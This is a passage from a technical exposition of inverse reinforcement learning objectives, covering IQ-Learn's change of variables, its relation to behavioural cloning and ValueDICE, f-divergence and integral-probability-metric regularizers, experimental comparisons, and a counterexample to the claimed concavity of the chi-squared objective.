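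Garg and colleagues then restrict the regularizer to the form ψ(r) = E_ρE[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function of a single number. With φ(x) = x there is no penalty, and with φ(x) = x − x²/4 the penalty is a quarter of the mean squared reward on the expert's data. Because the penalty averages over the expert's visits, it leaves the reward of any unvisited pair free, and such a reward can still run off to minus infinity. With this form of ψ, the expert's term and the penalty combine into one:

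J(π,Q) = E_ρE[φ(T^πQ)] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V^π(s_0)].

### Minimizing over the policy

It remains to minimize over π, and the result depends on what stays fixed while π varies.

For a fixed Q, the soft value V^π(s) is never larger than the log-sum-exp value V(s), and the two are equal only if π matches the softmax policy π_Q in that state. The term −(1−γ)·E_p0[V^π(s_0)] is therefore smallest at π_Q. Every entry of the reward T^πQ is also smallest there, because T^πQ subtracts γ·E[V^π(s')] from Q. If φ is non-decreasing, φ(T^πQ) is smallest at π_Q too, so π_Q minimizes both terms of J.

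This argument fails if φ starts to decrease. For example, φ(x) = x − x²/4 rises until x = 2 and then falls. In the process with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the table Q = (21.14, 19.14) has the implied reward (2, 0). The expert in this example chooses A with probability 0.881, as π_Q does.

| Learner's policy | J(π,Q), with Q fixed | L(π,r_Q), with the reward fixed at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
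| Softmax policy π_Q | −1.246 | −1.246 |
| Always A | −1.223 | −1.119 |
| Always B | −1.721 | 0.881 |

With Q fixed, the minimizer is the policy that always takes the worse action, B. This policy lowers V^π from 21.27 to 19.14 and so raises T^πQ from (2, 0) to (3.91, 1.91). The reward for A is now far beyond the peak of φ, so the expert's term drops from 0.88 to 0.19, which outweighs the gain of 0.21 in the other term. Garg and colleagues state without conditions in their main text that π_Q is the minimizer for a fixed Q, but the proof in their appendix assumes a non-decreasing φ. For other choices of φ, they consider only pairs of policies and Q-functions whose rewards lie where φ is still rising. This Q paired with the policy "always B" does not meet this restriction.

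The right-hand column keeps the reward fixed at r_Q = T*Q instead. Now only E_ρπ[r_Q] + H(π) depends on the policy, and L is smallest when this sum is largest. That is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on the reward r_Q. Its solution is π_Q, because Q is by construction the optimal soft Q-function for r_Q, and the optimal value is (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)]. So for every φ,

min over π of L(π,r_Q) = J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s')])] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)],

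with V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

This is enough to justify J*. As Q runs over all tables, r_Q runs over all rewards, taking each one exactly once, because T* is a bijection. Therefore

max over Q of J*(Q) = max over r, min over π, of L(π,r),

and a table that maximizes J* gives both an optimal reward r_Q and the policy π_Q that is optimal for it. The argument doesn't use the slope of φ, and it needs neither T^π nor the minimax theorem. The minimax theorem is still necessary for the further conclusion that π_Q solves the imitation problem, in which the minimum over policies comes first.

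*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) follows the same steps. It starts from the imitation problem, swaps the maximum and the minimum, solves the reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward, and then changes variables.

J* still contains the inner problem, but choosing Q already determines the best achievable value, leaving only the corresponding reward to compute.

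### Without a regularizer, the objective is the log-likelihood

The telescoping identity holds for the expert's occupancy measure as well as the learner's. Applying it with μ = ρ_E turns the starting-state term of J* into an average over the expert's data, and the next-state values then cancel:

E_ρE[r_Q] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)] = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − γ·V(s')] − E_ρE[V(s) − γ·V(s')] = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)].

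Since Q(s,a) − V(s) is log π_Q(a|s), the objective is

J*(Q) = E_ρE[log π_Q(a|s)] − ψ(r_Q).

If φ(x) = x, then ψ is zero and only the expert's log-likelihood remains. Maximizing it is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to give high probability to the expert's recorded actions. Kang derives the same identity and writes the log-likelihood as −H(π_E) minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's policy to π_Q. The log-likelihood is therefore at most −H(π_E), and it reaches this value when π_Q matches the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

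The identity holds in the two-state example. Suppose the expert starts in state 1, stays with probability one half, and chooses uniformly in state 2. Its average implied reward is −0.484, and subtracting 0.1·V(1) = 0.231 gives −0.715. The log-likelihood averages −0.813 in state 1 and −0.693 in state 2. Weighting these averages by 0.182 and 0.818 also gives −0.715.

For a given expert occupancy, the transition probabilities affect the exact objective only through the regularizer. The log-likelihood depends on which actions the expert took in which states, not on where those actions lead. The decomposition holds for any ψ that depends only on the reward, whether or not some φ encodes it. Most implementations of behavioural cloning weight all steps of a demonstration equally, but here ρ_E gives step t the weight γ^t. With a separate Q-value for every state-action pair, these weights don't change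 the best policy in the states the expert visits, because the policy in each state can be optimized independently. They do matter for a neural network that cannot fit every state.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the identity for language models. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so transitions are deterministic. The text has finite length, and γ = 1. In this setting, behavioural cloning is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The derivation above shows that the identity doesn't require deterministic transitions or γ = 1. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for each token. The identity equally supports the opposite reading, that inverse reinforcement learning without a regularizer extracts nothing from the demonstrations that behavioural cloning would not. Adding any function of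 the state to Q changes the implied reward but not the log-likelihood. The paper also bounds the reward's error by the policy's error, but this bound requires a strongly convex ψ, which the unregularized case lacks.

A restriction on the rewards brings the dynamics back in. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, study rewards that are weighted sums of given features. They prove that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is then the dual of a likelihood problem, which maximizes the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions over the policies that are optimal for some such reward. Which policies these are depends on the transition probabilities. The restriction is itself a regularizer, one that is infinite for every reward outside the permitted set. (Their theorem equates the best log-likelihood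 with the largest entropy. Since log-probabilities are never positive and entropy is never negative, one side needs a minus sign.)

Garg and colleagues ran two experiments that give some evidence of how much the regularizer contributes. They trained an agent on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, from one expert trajectory, with γ = 0.99 in one experiment and γ = 0 in the other. Training converged at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0 it was unstable and the agent's returns decayed. They attribute the difference to the dynamics. However, at γ = 0 the implied reward is Q itself, so the experiments compare a penalty on Q − γ·V(s') with a penalty on Q. They don't include behavioural cloning without a penalty, and they cover only one task.

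Wulfmeier and colleagues made that comparison on language models. The implied reward is V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ·V(s'), and their objective is the negative log-likelihood plus λ times the square of this reward, so λ = 0 gives behavioural cloning. (They print the convex conjugate behind this penalty as t − t²/4, which isn't convex. Using t + t²/4 gives their final objective up to a constant factor.) They fine-tuned T5 models on school mathematics problems and news summaries, and they report slightly better task performance and more varied output than with plain maximum likelihood. Training began with a short phase of pure maximum likelihood, so the regularizer modified behavioural cloning in these experiments without replacing it.

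### Why ValueDICE still needs a separate policy

ValueDICE uses the same substitution and the same cancellation, but it still has to optimize two functions against each other. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, set out to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ_π to ρ_E. A standard formula expresses the negative of this divergence as the minimum, over functions x, of

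log E_ρE[exp x(s,a)] − E_ρπ[x(s,a)].

They substitute x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s',a')], where the next action a' comes from π. The second term then telescopes to (1−γ)·E[ν(s_0,a_0)], and no average over the learner's occupancy remains. The resulting problem is

max over π, min over ν, of log E_ρE[exp(ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s',a')])] − (1−γ)·E[ν(s_0,a_0)].

Here −x corresponds to the reward and −ν to the Q-function, so no separate reinforcement learning algorithm has to train a policy on an explicit reward. Telescoping by itself removes the need for fresh samples from the learner, but the policy remains in the problem. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) therefore classes ValueDICE, like the earlier adversarial methods, as a saddle-point problem.

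Without the entropy term, the expert's policy cannot be recovered from ν. Kostrikov and colleagues show that the best x for a given policy is log(ρ_π/ρ_E) plus a constant. When the learner matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so x is constant, and so is ν. A constant ν gives every action the same value. With the entropy term, each table Q has exactly one optimal policy, which is the softmax of Q. At the solution, Q therefore determines the expert's action probabilities, and a second function to store them is unnecessary.

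Kostrikov and colleagues alternate between updating ν and π, without training ν to its optimum before each policy update, and set the policy's learning rate to one hundredth of ν's. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues later proposed an entropy-regularized objective to fix several problems with ValueDICE, including the biased gradients that come from taking the logarithm of an average.

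With continuous actions, Garg and colleagues also keep a separate policy, because the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that they cannot compute exactly. For a fixed Q, their policy update moves π towards π_Q, whatever φ is, whereas the adversarial update in ValueDICE follows the gradient of the objective. In the example with Q = (21.14, 19.14), a learner that follows the gradient of J downhill ends up always choosing B if it starts out choosing A less than about 46% of the time. From the same starting point, the update of Garg and colleagues leads to the softmax policy. They claim that their update is guaranteed to converge to the saddle point, but they give a geometric argument instead of a full proof.

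### How much computation the substitution saves

Since J* is an explicit function of Q, gradient ascent can maximize it directly. Write w(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a)·φ'(r_Q(s,a)), where φ' is the slope of φ. Differentiating J* gives

∂J*/∂Q(s,a) = w(s,a) − π_Q(a|s)·[(1−γ)·p_0(s) + γ·Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')·w(s',a')].

Computing this gradient takes one pass over the table for the values and implied rewards, and another to move the weights w one step forward, and neither pass has to run to convergence. With φ(x) = x, the weights are ρ_E and the bracket is the expert's total weight on state s, so the gradient is that weight times π_E(a|s) − π_Q(a|s), which is the gradient of behavioural cloning.

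In the one-state example, where the expert picks A with probability 0.731, the search starts from Q = (0, 0) with a step size of 1 and produces the same sequence of policies as the nested loop. It converges to Q = (0.5, −0.5), which implies the reward (−0.23, −1.23). The nested loop arrived at the reward (0.5, −0.5), and the expert's reward was (1, 0). All three rewards give A an advantage of 1 over B and lead to the same policy.

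On the ten-by-ten grid, one gradient takes about as much computation as two or three sweeps of soft value iteration. The nested loop takes up to 1,012 sweeps per reward at γ = 0.99, or 75 at γ = 0.9, plus the forward propagation. The substitution therefore reduces the computation per step by a factor of several hundred at γ = 0.99 and a few dozen at γ = 0.9, if each solve starts from zero and runs to full accuracy.

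The saving in total time can be much smaller than the saving per step, because a search over Q may take more steps. Adding a constant c to every Q-value changes the implied rewards by only (1−γ)·c. If the regularizer favours a different overall level of reward, Q has to move 1/(1−γ) times as far as the reward would, and the gradient in that direction is only 1−γ times as large. At γ = 0.99, plain gradient ascent would need roughly 10,000 times as many steps to correct the level with the same step size. The policy doesn't depend on this level, so the delay affects only the recovered reward.

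Garg and colleagues compared total running time once, in 2021, on a small grid world. They tested an open-source implementation of classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning against their own method, which they wrote as a modification of tabular value iteration. Their method skips the classical program's backward pass, which computes soft values and action probabilities for the current reward. They report that it recovered very similar rewards and ran more than three times as fast.

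This supports the claim that the substitution works in practice, but it is weak evidence for the size of the gain. The comparison covers one environment and one implementation of the older method, and the similarity of the rewards is shown only in a picture of the two reward maps, without a numerical measure. Garg and colleagues don't report the discount factor, the stopping rules or the number of outer steps for either program. A factor of three is well below the saving per step calculated above, perhaps because the classical program stopped its inner solves early or because the search over Q took more steps. The reported figures aren't enough to tell which.

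Zeng and colleagues avoid the nested loop without changing variables. Their algorithm keeps an explicit reward and alternates between improving the policy once and taking one gradient step on the reward. They prove that the algorithm comes within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², even when the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters. Each step still requires the current policy's soft Q-function and a new trajectory sampled from that policy, while optimizing J* requires neither.

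## Which divergences between expert and learner can the objective express?

To see which distances between learner and expert the penalty ψ can produce, hold the policy fixed and let only the reward vary. With ψ(r) = E_ρE[r − φ(r)], the objective L is E_ρE[φ(r)] − E_ρπ[r] − H(π), and the entropy does not depend on r. Maximizing the other two terms defines

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r of E_ρE[φ(r)] − E_ρπ[r].

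By the minimax theorem, the learner's policy minimizes d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π). Garg and colleagues obtain f-divergences for the distance d by choosing φ, and integral probability metrics by restricting the set of rewards.

### From a convex function to φ

An f-divergence depends on the ratio t = ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a), which is 2 where the learner goes twice as often as the expert. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

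D_f(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = E_ρE[f(t)].

For example, f(t) = (t−1)² gives the Pearson χ²-divergence, and f(t) = t·log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from ρ_π to ρ_E.

The convex conjugate turns this average into a maximum over rewards. It is

f*(y) = max over t ≥ 0 of (t·y − f(t)),

the largest amount by which the line of slope y through the origin exceeds f. Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function (if f has no jump at the edge of its domain), so f(t) is the maximum over y of t·y − f*(y). Substitute this for f at each state-action pair, multiply by ρ_E and write y = −r. Since every pair has its own r, the sum of the separate maxima is a single maximum over reward tables:

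D_f(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = max over r of E_ρE[−f*(−r)] − E_ρπ[r].

This is d(ρ_π, ρ_E) with φ(x) = −f*(−x).

We can check this with one state and two actions, where the expert has probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the learner has (0.5, 0.5) and f(t) = (t−1)². Computed directly, the divergence is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 = 1.778. The best reward is 2(1−t), or (0.889, −8), and φ(x) = x − x²/4 in this range. The expert's term is then −1.778 and the learner's average reward is −3.556. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.778, which matches the direct calculation.

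*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) credits the variational formula to Nguyen and colleagues (2010). Its imitation objective has the two distributions in the opposite order from the one used here, which puts f* inside the learner's average. That average would not telescope, because telescoping needs a term that is linear in the reward. With ρ_π in the numerator of t, the learner's term is E_ρπ[r], which is linear. No divergence is lost, since swapping the two distributions only replaces f(t) with t·f(1/t).

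Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, reach the same objective without starting from a reward. They minimize D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_E) over tables ρ that satisfy the linear equations for occupancy measures under a given policy. Each equation gets a Lagrange multiplier, a price for violating it, and they call the multiplier for the pair (s,a) Q(s,a). Eliminating ρ leaves

max over π, min over Q, of (1−γ)·E[Q(s_0,a_0)] + E_ρE[f*(γ·E[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a))].

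The argument of f* is the negative of the implied reward, here without the entropy term. Adding the entropy to the next-state value, as they suggest, gives the objective of Garg and colleagues with its sign reversed. So the Q-table that the inverse operator converts into a reward also contains the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints on the flow of probability between states.

### Why φ never has to decrease

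Substituting the definition of f* into φ(x) = −f*(−x) gives

φ(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of (f(t) + t·x).

For each t, the expression in brackets is a straight line in x with slope t, and φ(x) is the lowest value among these lines at x. This makes φ concave, and because none of the lines slopes downwards, φ never decreases. Where φ is smooth, its slope is the t that attains the minimum, and the best reward satisfies φ'(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E, or equivalently r = −f'(ρ_π/ρ_E).

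The condition t ≥ 0 matters for χ². With f(t) = α(t−1)², the minimum over all real t lies at t = 1 − x/(2α) and gives φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). Once x exceeds 2α, that t is negative, which no ratio of probabilities can be. Over non-negative ratios the minimum is then at t = 0, so

φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) for x ≤ 2α, and φ(x) = α for x > 2α.

Garg and colleagues use the parabola for every x and exclude its falling side from their analysis. The flattened version makes this exclusion unnecessary. In the earlier example with Q = (21.14, 19.14) and α = 1, flattening raises the objective for the policy "always B" from −1.721 to −0.914, so the softmax policy, at −1.246, is again the minimizer for a fixed Q. Both versions express the same divergence because the best reward, 2α(1−t), never exceeds 2α. The slope of φ also affects whether J* is concave.

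Sikchi and colleagues use the same non-negative conjugate when they remove the policy from their problem and search over state values alone. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) instead limits y with a linear inequality that follows from requiring the ratios to be positive. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves a related monotonicity result for whole distributions: raising a reward never lowers the maximum of average reward minus the f-divergence from the expert.

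Garg and colleagues use the symbol α in two ways. Their main text's summary of regularizers gives the penalty as αr² and the distance as χ²/(4α). Their implementation and appendix use a penalty of r²/(4α) and a distance of α·χ², as above. Raising α strengthens the penalty under the first convention and weakens it under the second, and the two agree only at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1r² under the first and 2.5r² under the second. Kang, in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), gives the penalty as r²/4 with a separate weight λ.

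### Six f-divergences and their rewards

The table gives φ for six common choices, with t = ρ_π/ρ_E. Forward KL is the divergence from the expert to the learner, and reverse KL is the divergence from the learner to the expert. Squared Hellinger compares the square roots of the probabilities. Jensen–Shannon averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, and the f below gives twice that average. The last two columns show the reward when the learner visits a state-action pair half as often as the expert and when it visits twice as often.

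| Divergence | f(t) | φ(x) | Optimal reward | t = 0.5 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | 1 + log x, for x > 0 | 1/t | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | −exp(−x−1), for all x | −1 − log t | −0.31 | −1.69 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | x/(1+x), for x > −1 | 1/√t − 1 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Pearson χ², α = 1 | (t−1)² | x − x²/4 up to x = 2, then 1 | 2(1−t) | 1.00 | −2.00 |
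| Total variation | ½·abs(t−1) | x from −½ to ½, then ½ | ½ if t < 1, −½ if t > 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t·log t − (t+1)·log((t+1)/2) | log(2 − exp(−x)), for x > −log 2 | log((1 + 1/t)/2) | 0.41 | −0.29 |

Every reward falls as t rises, so the learner gets more reward where it goes too rarely and less where it goes too often. The size of the reward at extreme ratios depends on the divergence. At t = 10, the χ² reward is −18, while the Hellinger reward is −0.68 and never falls below −1. At t = 0.01, the forward KL reward is 100, while the χ² reward is 1.98 and never exceeds 2. Forward KL therefore mainly corrects the learner for missing things the expert does, while χ² mainly corrects it for doing things the expert rarely does.

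The level of the reward does not show how closely the learner matches the expert. When they match exactly (t = 1), forward KL gives a reward of 1 everywhere, reverse KL gives −1, total variation allows 0, and the others give 0. Adding c·(t−1) to f lowers every optimal reward by c but leaves the divergence unchanged, because t averages to 1 under ρ_E.

Outside the ranges in the table, φ is minus infinity, a restriction that Garg and colleagues omit when they list these functions. This restriction can cause problems at the first step. If every entry of Q starts at zero, the implied reward is −γ·log|A|, which is −1.59 on the grid with five actions and γ = 0.99. That is outside the range for every divergence of the six except reverse KL and χ². To start inside the range for forward KL, every Q-value would have to begin above 159.

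The lower limits on the reward also determine the penalty for visiting state-action pairs that the expert never visits. The ratio t is infinite at these pairs, and the standard definition of the divergence sets the penalty per unit of the learner's weight to the limit of f(t)/t. This penalty is 0 for forward KL, 1 for squared Hellinger, log 2 for Jensen–Shannon and ½ for total variation. In each case it equals the negative of the lowest reward that φ allows. For χ² and reverse KL, the reward has no lower limit and the penalty is infinite. Where lower limits exist, they keep rewards at unvisited pairs from falling to minus infinity only if the algorithm enforces them at every pair, not just on the expert's data.

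### Integral probability metrics

An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest difference in expectation between two distributions over a set F of test functions. To obtain one, set φ(x) = x and allow only rewards in F:

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r in F of E_ρE[r] − E_ρπ[r].

The usual definition takes the absolute value of the difference. This gives the same value when F contains −r whenever it contains r, as in the three cases below.

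Rewards bounded by R_max in absolute value give the total variation distance, up to a constant factor. The best reward is R_max wherever the expert visits more often than the learner and −R_max wherever the learner visits more often, so the maximum is R_max times the sum of |ρ_E − ρ_π|, which is 2R_max times the total variation distance. Setting R_max = ½ gives the total variation distance in the table of f-divergences.

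The Wasserstein-1 distance comes from rewards that change gradually. If |r(x) − r(y)| is at most K times the distance between state-action pairs x and y, then the maximum is K times the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn ρ_π into ρ_E. Maximum mean discrepancy comes from limiting the reward to the unit ball of the function space defined by a kernel k(x,y), which measures the similarity between pairs. Up to a scale factor, the best reward at a pair z is then z's average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's.

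The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy can distinguish a learner that is close to the expert from one that is far away. Suppose the expert always stands at position 0 on a line and the learner always stands at position 1. If the learner moves to position 10, the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 10, and maximum mean discrepancy with the kernel exp(−distance²/2) rises from 0.89 to 1.41, close to its limit of √2. Total variation stays at 1, and the χ²-divergence is infinite at both positions.

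Integral probability metrics (IPMs) are harder to use than f-divergences when searching over Q. A Lipschitz or kernel constraint links the rewards of different state-action pairs, so no function φ of a single reward can encode it. Instead, the whole implied reward T*Q has to stay inside F, and the set of Q-tables that satisfy this may not be convex.

For total variation, Garg and colleagues bound Q instead, using a tanh activation that keeps every Q-value within (½ + log|A|)/(1−γ) of zero. Rewards between −½ and ½ always give Q-values within this bound, but so do some much larger rewards. On the five-action grid at γ = 0.99, the bound allows Q-values between −211 and 211. If an action has a Q-value of 211 and leads to a state where every Q-value is −211, its implied reward is about 418. For the Wasserstein distance, Garg and colleagues use a gradient penalty, which discourages steep functions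 but doesn't exclude them.

### The entropy term moves the learner away from the expert

Every distance in this section is zero when ρ_π = ρ_E, but the learner minimizes the distance minus its policy's entropy. For a smooth f, a small step away from the expert raises the f-divergence in proportion to the square of the step. If the step makes the policy more random, the entropy rises in proportion to the step itself. The learner can therefore lower its objective by being slightly more random than the expert, unless the expert's policy already has the largest possible entropy.

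With one state, occupancy and policy are the same thing. Let the expert choose action A with probability 0.9 and let the learner choose it with probability p. For χ² the learner minimizes

α·(p − 0.9)²/0.09 + p·log p + (1−p)·log(1−p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2α(p − 0.9)/0.09 + log(p/(1−p)) = 0. At α = 1 the solution is p = 0.829, so the learner plays A about 83% of the time. The optimal reward is (0.158, −1.421), and its softmax also gives A a probability of 0.829, as it must at a saddle point. The learner plays A 89.1% of the time at α = 10 and 64% of the time at α = 0.1.

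Solving the same problem for the other divergences gives quite different learners:

| Divergence | Learner's probability of A | Curvature f''(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ², α = 1 | 83% | 2 |
| Reverse KL | 75% | 1 |
| Total variation | 73% | kink at t = 1 |
| Forward KL | 71% | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 65% | ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 65% | ½ |

Most of this spread reflects scale. Near t = 1, every smooth f-divergence is approximately f''(1)/2 times χ², and the order of the smooth divergences in the table follows their curvature. Multiplying squared Hellinger by 4 would give it the same curvature as χ² at t = 1. Total variation behaves differently because it has a kink there. In this example, when the entropy weight is below 0.455, even a tiny step away from the expert's policy adds more penalty than the entropy term gains, so the learner matches the expert exactly.

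In practice the entropy weight is often small. Garg and colleagues set it to 0.01 in their offline experiments, and at that weight all six learners in the example above play A between 89.6% and 90% of the time. They note that the learner "may not be exactly equal" to the expert at the saddle point and attribute this to regularization constraining the policy class. In the example, every policy is available, and the entropy term alone causes the gap. The gap also disappears if the penalty ψ is zero, because an unrestricted reward makes the distance infinite for any policy that differs from the expert's, and no gain in entropy can compensate.

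As *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* points out, all divergences have the same minimizer if the learner can match the expert exactly. The entropy term makes the choice of divergence matter even then, but it matters much more when the learner's policies are too limited to match the expert. Suppose an expert steers around an obstacle by turning to −1 or +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value, and the learner's policy must be a single normal distribution. Without an entropy term, minimizing forward KL gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the learner chooses a turn between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time, which the expert almost never does. Minimizing reverse KL gives a mean close to either −1 or +1 and a standard deviation close to 0.1, so the learner passes the obstacle on one side.

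*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) reports experiments in which the demonstrations contained several distinct behaviours. Learners that minimized reverse KL imitated only some of these behaviours, while those that minimized forward KL or Jensen–Shannon often behaved unsafely. The paper also notes that the variational formula gives only a lower bound on the divergence if the function class cannot represent the best test function. A neural network for Q has the same limitation, so a low value of the maximized objective does not prove that the learner is close to the expert.

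### Experiments that compare divergences

Garg and colleagues compared four divergences in 2021 on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Training was offline, from a single expert trajectory of which they kept every fifth step, and they repeated each run with 10 random seeds. Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger and χ² reached similar returns, and KL did worse. They don't state the direction of the KL divergence there, but they followed up with a comparison of three ways of writing reverse KL:

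| Form of reverse KL | Expert's term in the maximum | Optimal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, f(t) = t·log t | E_ρE[−exp(−r−1)] | log(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1 |
| Modified, f(t) = t·log t − t + 1 | E_ρE[1 − exp(−r)] | log(ρ_E/ρ_π) |
| Donsker–Varadhan | −log E_ρE[exp(−r)] | log(ρ_E/ρ_π) plus any constant |

ValueDICE uses the Donsker–Varadhan form. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) explains that this form has a logarithm because the maximum in the conjugate of the KL divergence runs only over probability distributions, instead of over all functions. Garg and colleagues print the Donsker–Varadhan form without the minus sign in front of the logarithm, and the modified form with a constant of −1 instead of +1. On LunarLander, with the same data and number of seeds, these two forms performed similarly, and the original form did noticeably worse. Garg and colleagues prefer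 the modified form because its gradient estimates are unbiased.

They suggest that the original form may have a problem with its set of optimal Q-functions. For an exact table, however, shifting every Q-value by 1/(1−γ) turns one objective into the other, up to a constant. At γ = 0.99, the original form's optimal Q-values are all 100 lower, but the policy is the same. A network that starts near zero has to move that far in the direction where gradient ascent is slowest, which could explain the worse result. Another possible cause is that some episodes end. If a program fixes the value after the final step at zero, a reward of −1 per step favours short episodes, and the two forms no longer lead to the same policy.

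These experiments cover one task, and the results appear only as box plots. They also test the offline version of the objective, which is the expert's log-likelihood minus the penalty ψ, so changing the divergence only changes the penalty on the expert's data. (*LS-IQ* (2023) studies a penalty that also covers the learner's data and finds that it minimizes a bounded χ²-divergence to a mixture of the two.)

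In their main experiments, Garg and colleagues used χ² and the Wasserstein distance because they found both more effective than total variation. This comparison is weak evidence about total variation itself, because their bound on Q enforces the total variation constraint so loosely. The Wasserstein version was harder to stabilize in complex environments, so their online results use only χ². They also report that combining the two penalties is more stable.

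Sikchi and colleagues later compared divergences in offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards and the divergence keeps the learner close to the data. They showed that an existing method, XQL, implicitly uses reverse KL, and traced its unstable training to the resulting exponential loss. The φ for reverse KL has the same exponential. At an implied reward of −10, its slope is about 8,100, compared with 6 for χ². Sikchi and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss with simple polynomials based on χ² and total variation. These polynomials are not the exact conjugates. For χ², their function is zero for y between −4 and 0, where the true conjugate is negative.

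Over nine simulated locomotion tasks, the reported scores average 76.6 for reverse KL, 75.7 for χ² and 77.6 for total variation, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Over six maze tasks, the averages are 28.8, 53.3 and 58.1, in the same order. The choice of divergence therefore hardly affected locomotion scores but made a large difference in the mazes, where total variation had the highest average.

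Evidence from imitation learning is mixed as well. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) switched its method to the Jensen–Shannon divergence and concluded that the design of the reward network contributed more than the choice of divergence. *f-GAIL* (2020) learned the function f along with the policy and reported that this produced better policies than fixed divergences on six physics-based control tasks. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) found large differences between KL and χ² on some tasks, and used χ² for all but three locomotion tasks (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah).

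That last paper also proposes a way to choose a divergence without running the policy. Its datasets mix a few expert trajectories with many poor ones, and the method weights the data before fitting a policy to it. On the tasks where results differed most between divergences, the policy's training loss jumped at the start for whichever divergence later performed worse. The proposed explanation is that the worse divergence put too much weight on the poor data, which is more varied and therefore harder to fit. The test does not carry over directly to the objective J*, which uses only expert data and has no such weights.

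## Is the problem over Q really concave?

A continuous function is concave if its value halfway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. Every local maximum of a concave function is a global one, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Garg and colleagues state that J* is concave in Q and conclude that it has a unique maximum. They put no condition on φ in the statement, but their proof assumes that φ never decreases. Most of their experiments use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which decreases once the reward x exceeds 2α.

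### A non-decreasing φ makes J* concave

The objective is

J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(r_Q)] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)], with r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s')].

For any fixed action probabilities q, the sum Σ_a q(a)·(Q(s,a) − log q(a)) is affine in Q. V(s) is the maximum of these sums over all q, so it is convex in Q, because a maximum of affine functions is convex. Averaging V over next states keeps it convex. Subtracting a convex function from the linear term Q(s,a) gives a concave one, so every entry of the implied reward is concave in Q.

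Now let r₁ and r₂ be the implied rewards of two tables at some state-action pair, and let r_m be the implied reward of the tables' midpoint. Then

φ(r_m) ≥ φ((r₁ + r₂)/2) ≥ (φ(r₁) + φ(r₂))/2.

The left inequality holds because r_m is at least (r₁ + r₂)/2 and φ never decreases, and the right one holds because φ is concave. The starting-state term is also concave, because it is a negative multiple of a convex function, so J* is a sum of concave functions.

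There is also a shorter proof that J* is concave when φ is concave and non-decreasing. For a fixed policy π, T^π is affine in Q, so J(π,Q) is concave in Q. The minimum of J(π,Q) over policies is therefore concave too. Because φ is non-decreasing, the softmax policy attains this minimum, so J* equals it. If a concave φ decreases somewhere, the minimum is still concave, but J* can lie above it, so this proof no longer applies.

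### The plain χ² formula gives a counterexample

We calculated the following counterexample and the other numerical examples below ourselves. It has one state that always leads back to itself, two actions, γ = 0.9 and α = ½, so φ(x) = x − x²/2 peaks at x = 1. The table Q = (30, 30) has V = 30.693 and an implied reward of 2.376 for both actions, well past the peak.

Now move along the line Q = (30+t, 30−t). At t = 0, V has slope 0 and second derivative 1. The two implied rewards have slopes 1 and −1, and both have second derivative −0.9. Since φ' = 1 − 2.376 = −1.376 and φ'' = −1, the second derivative of J* is

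−1 + (−1.376)·(−0.9) − 0.1 ≈ +0.14.

A concave function cannot have a positive second derivative along any line. The result doesn't depend on the expert's probabilities, because both actions have the same implied reward. If the expert picks each action half the time, J* is −3.510 at both (30.5, 29.5) and (29.5, 30.5), but −3.516 at their midpoint.

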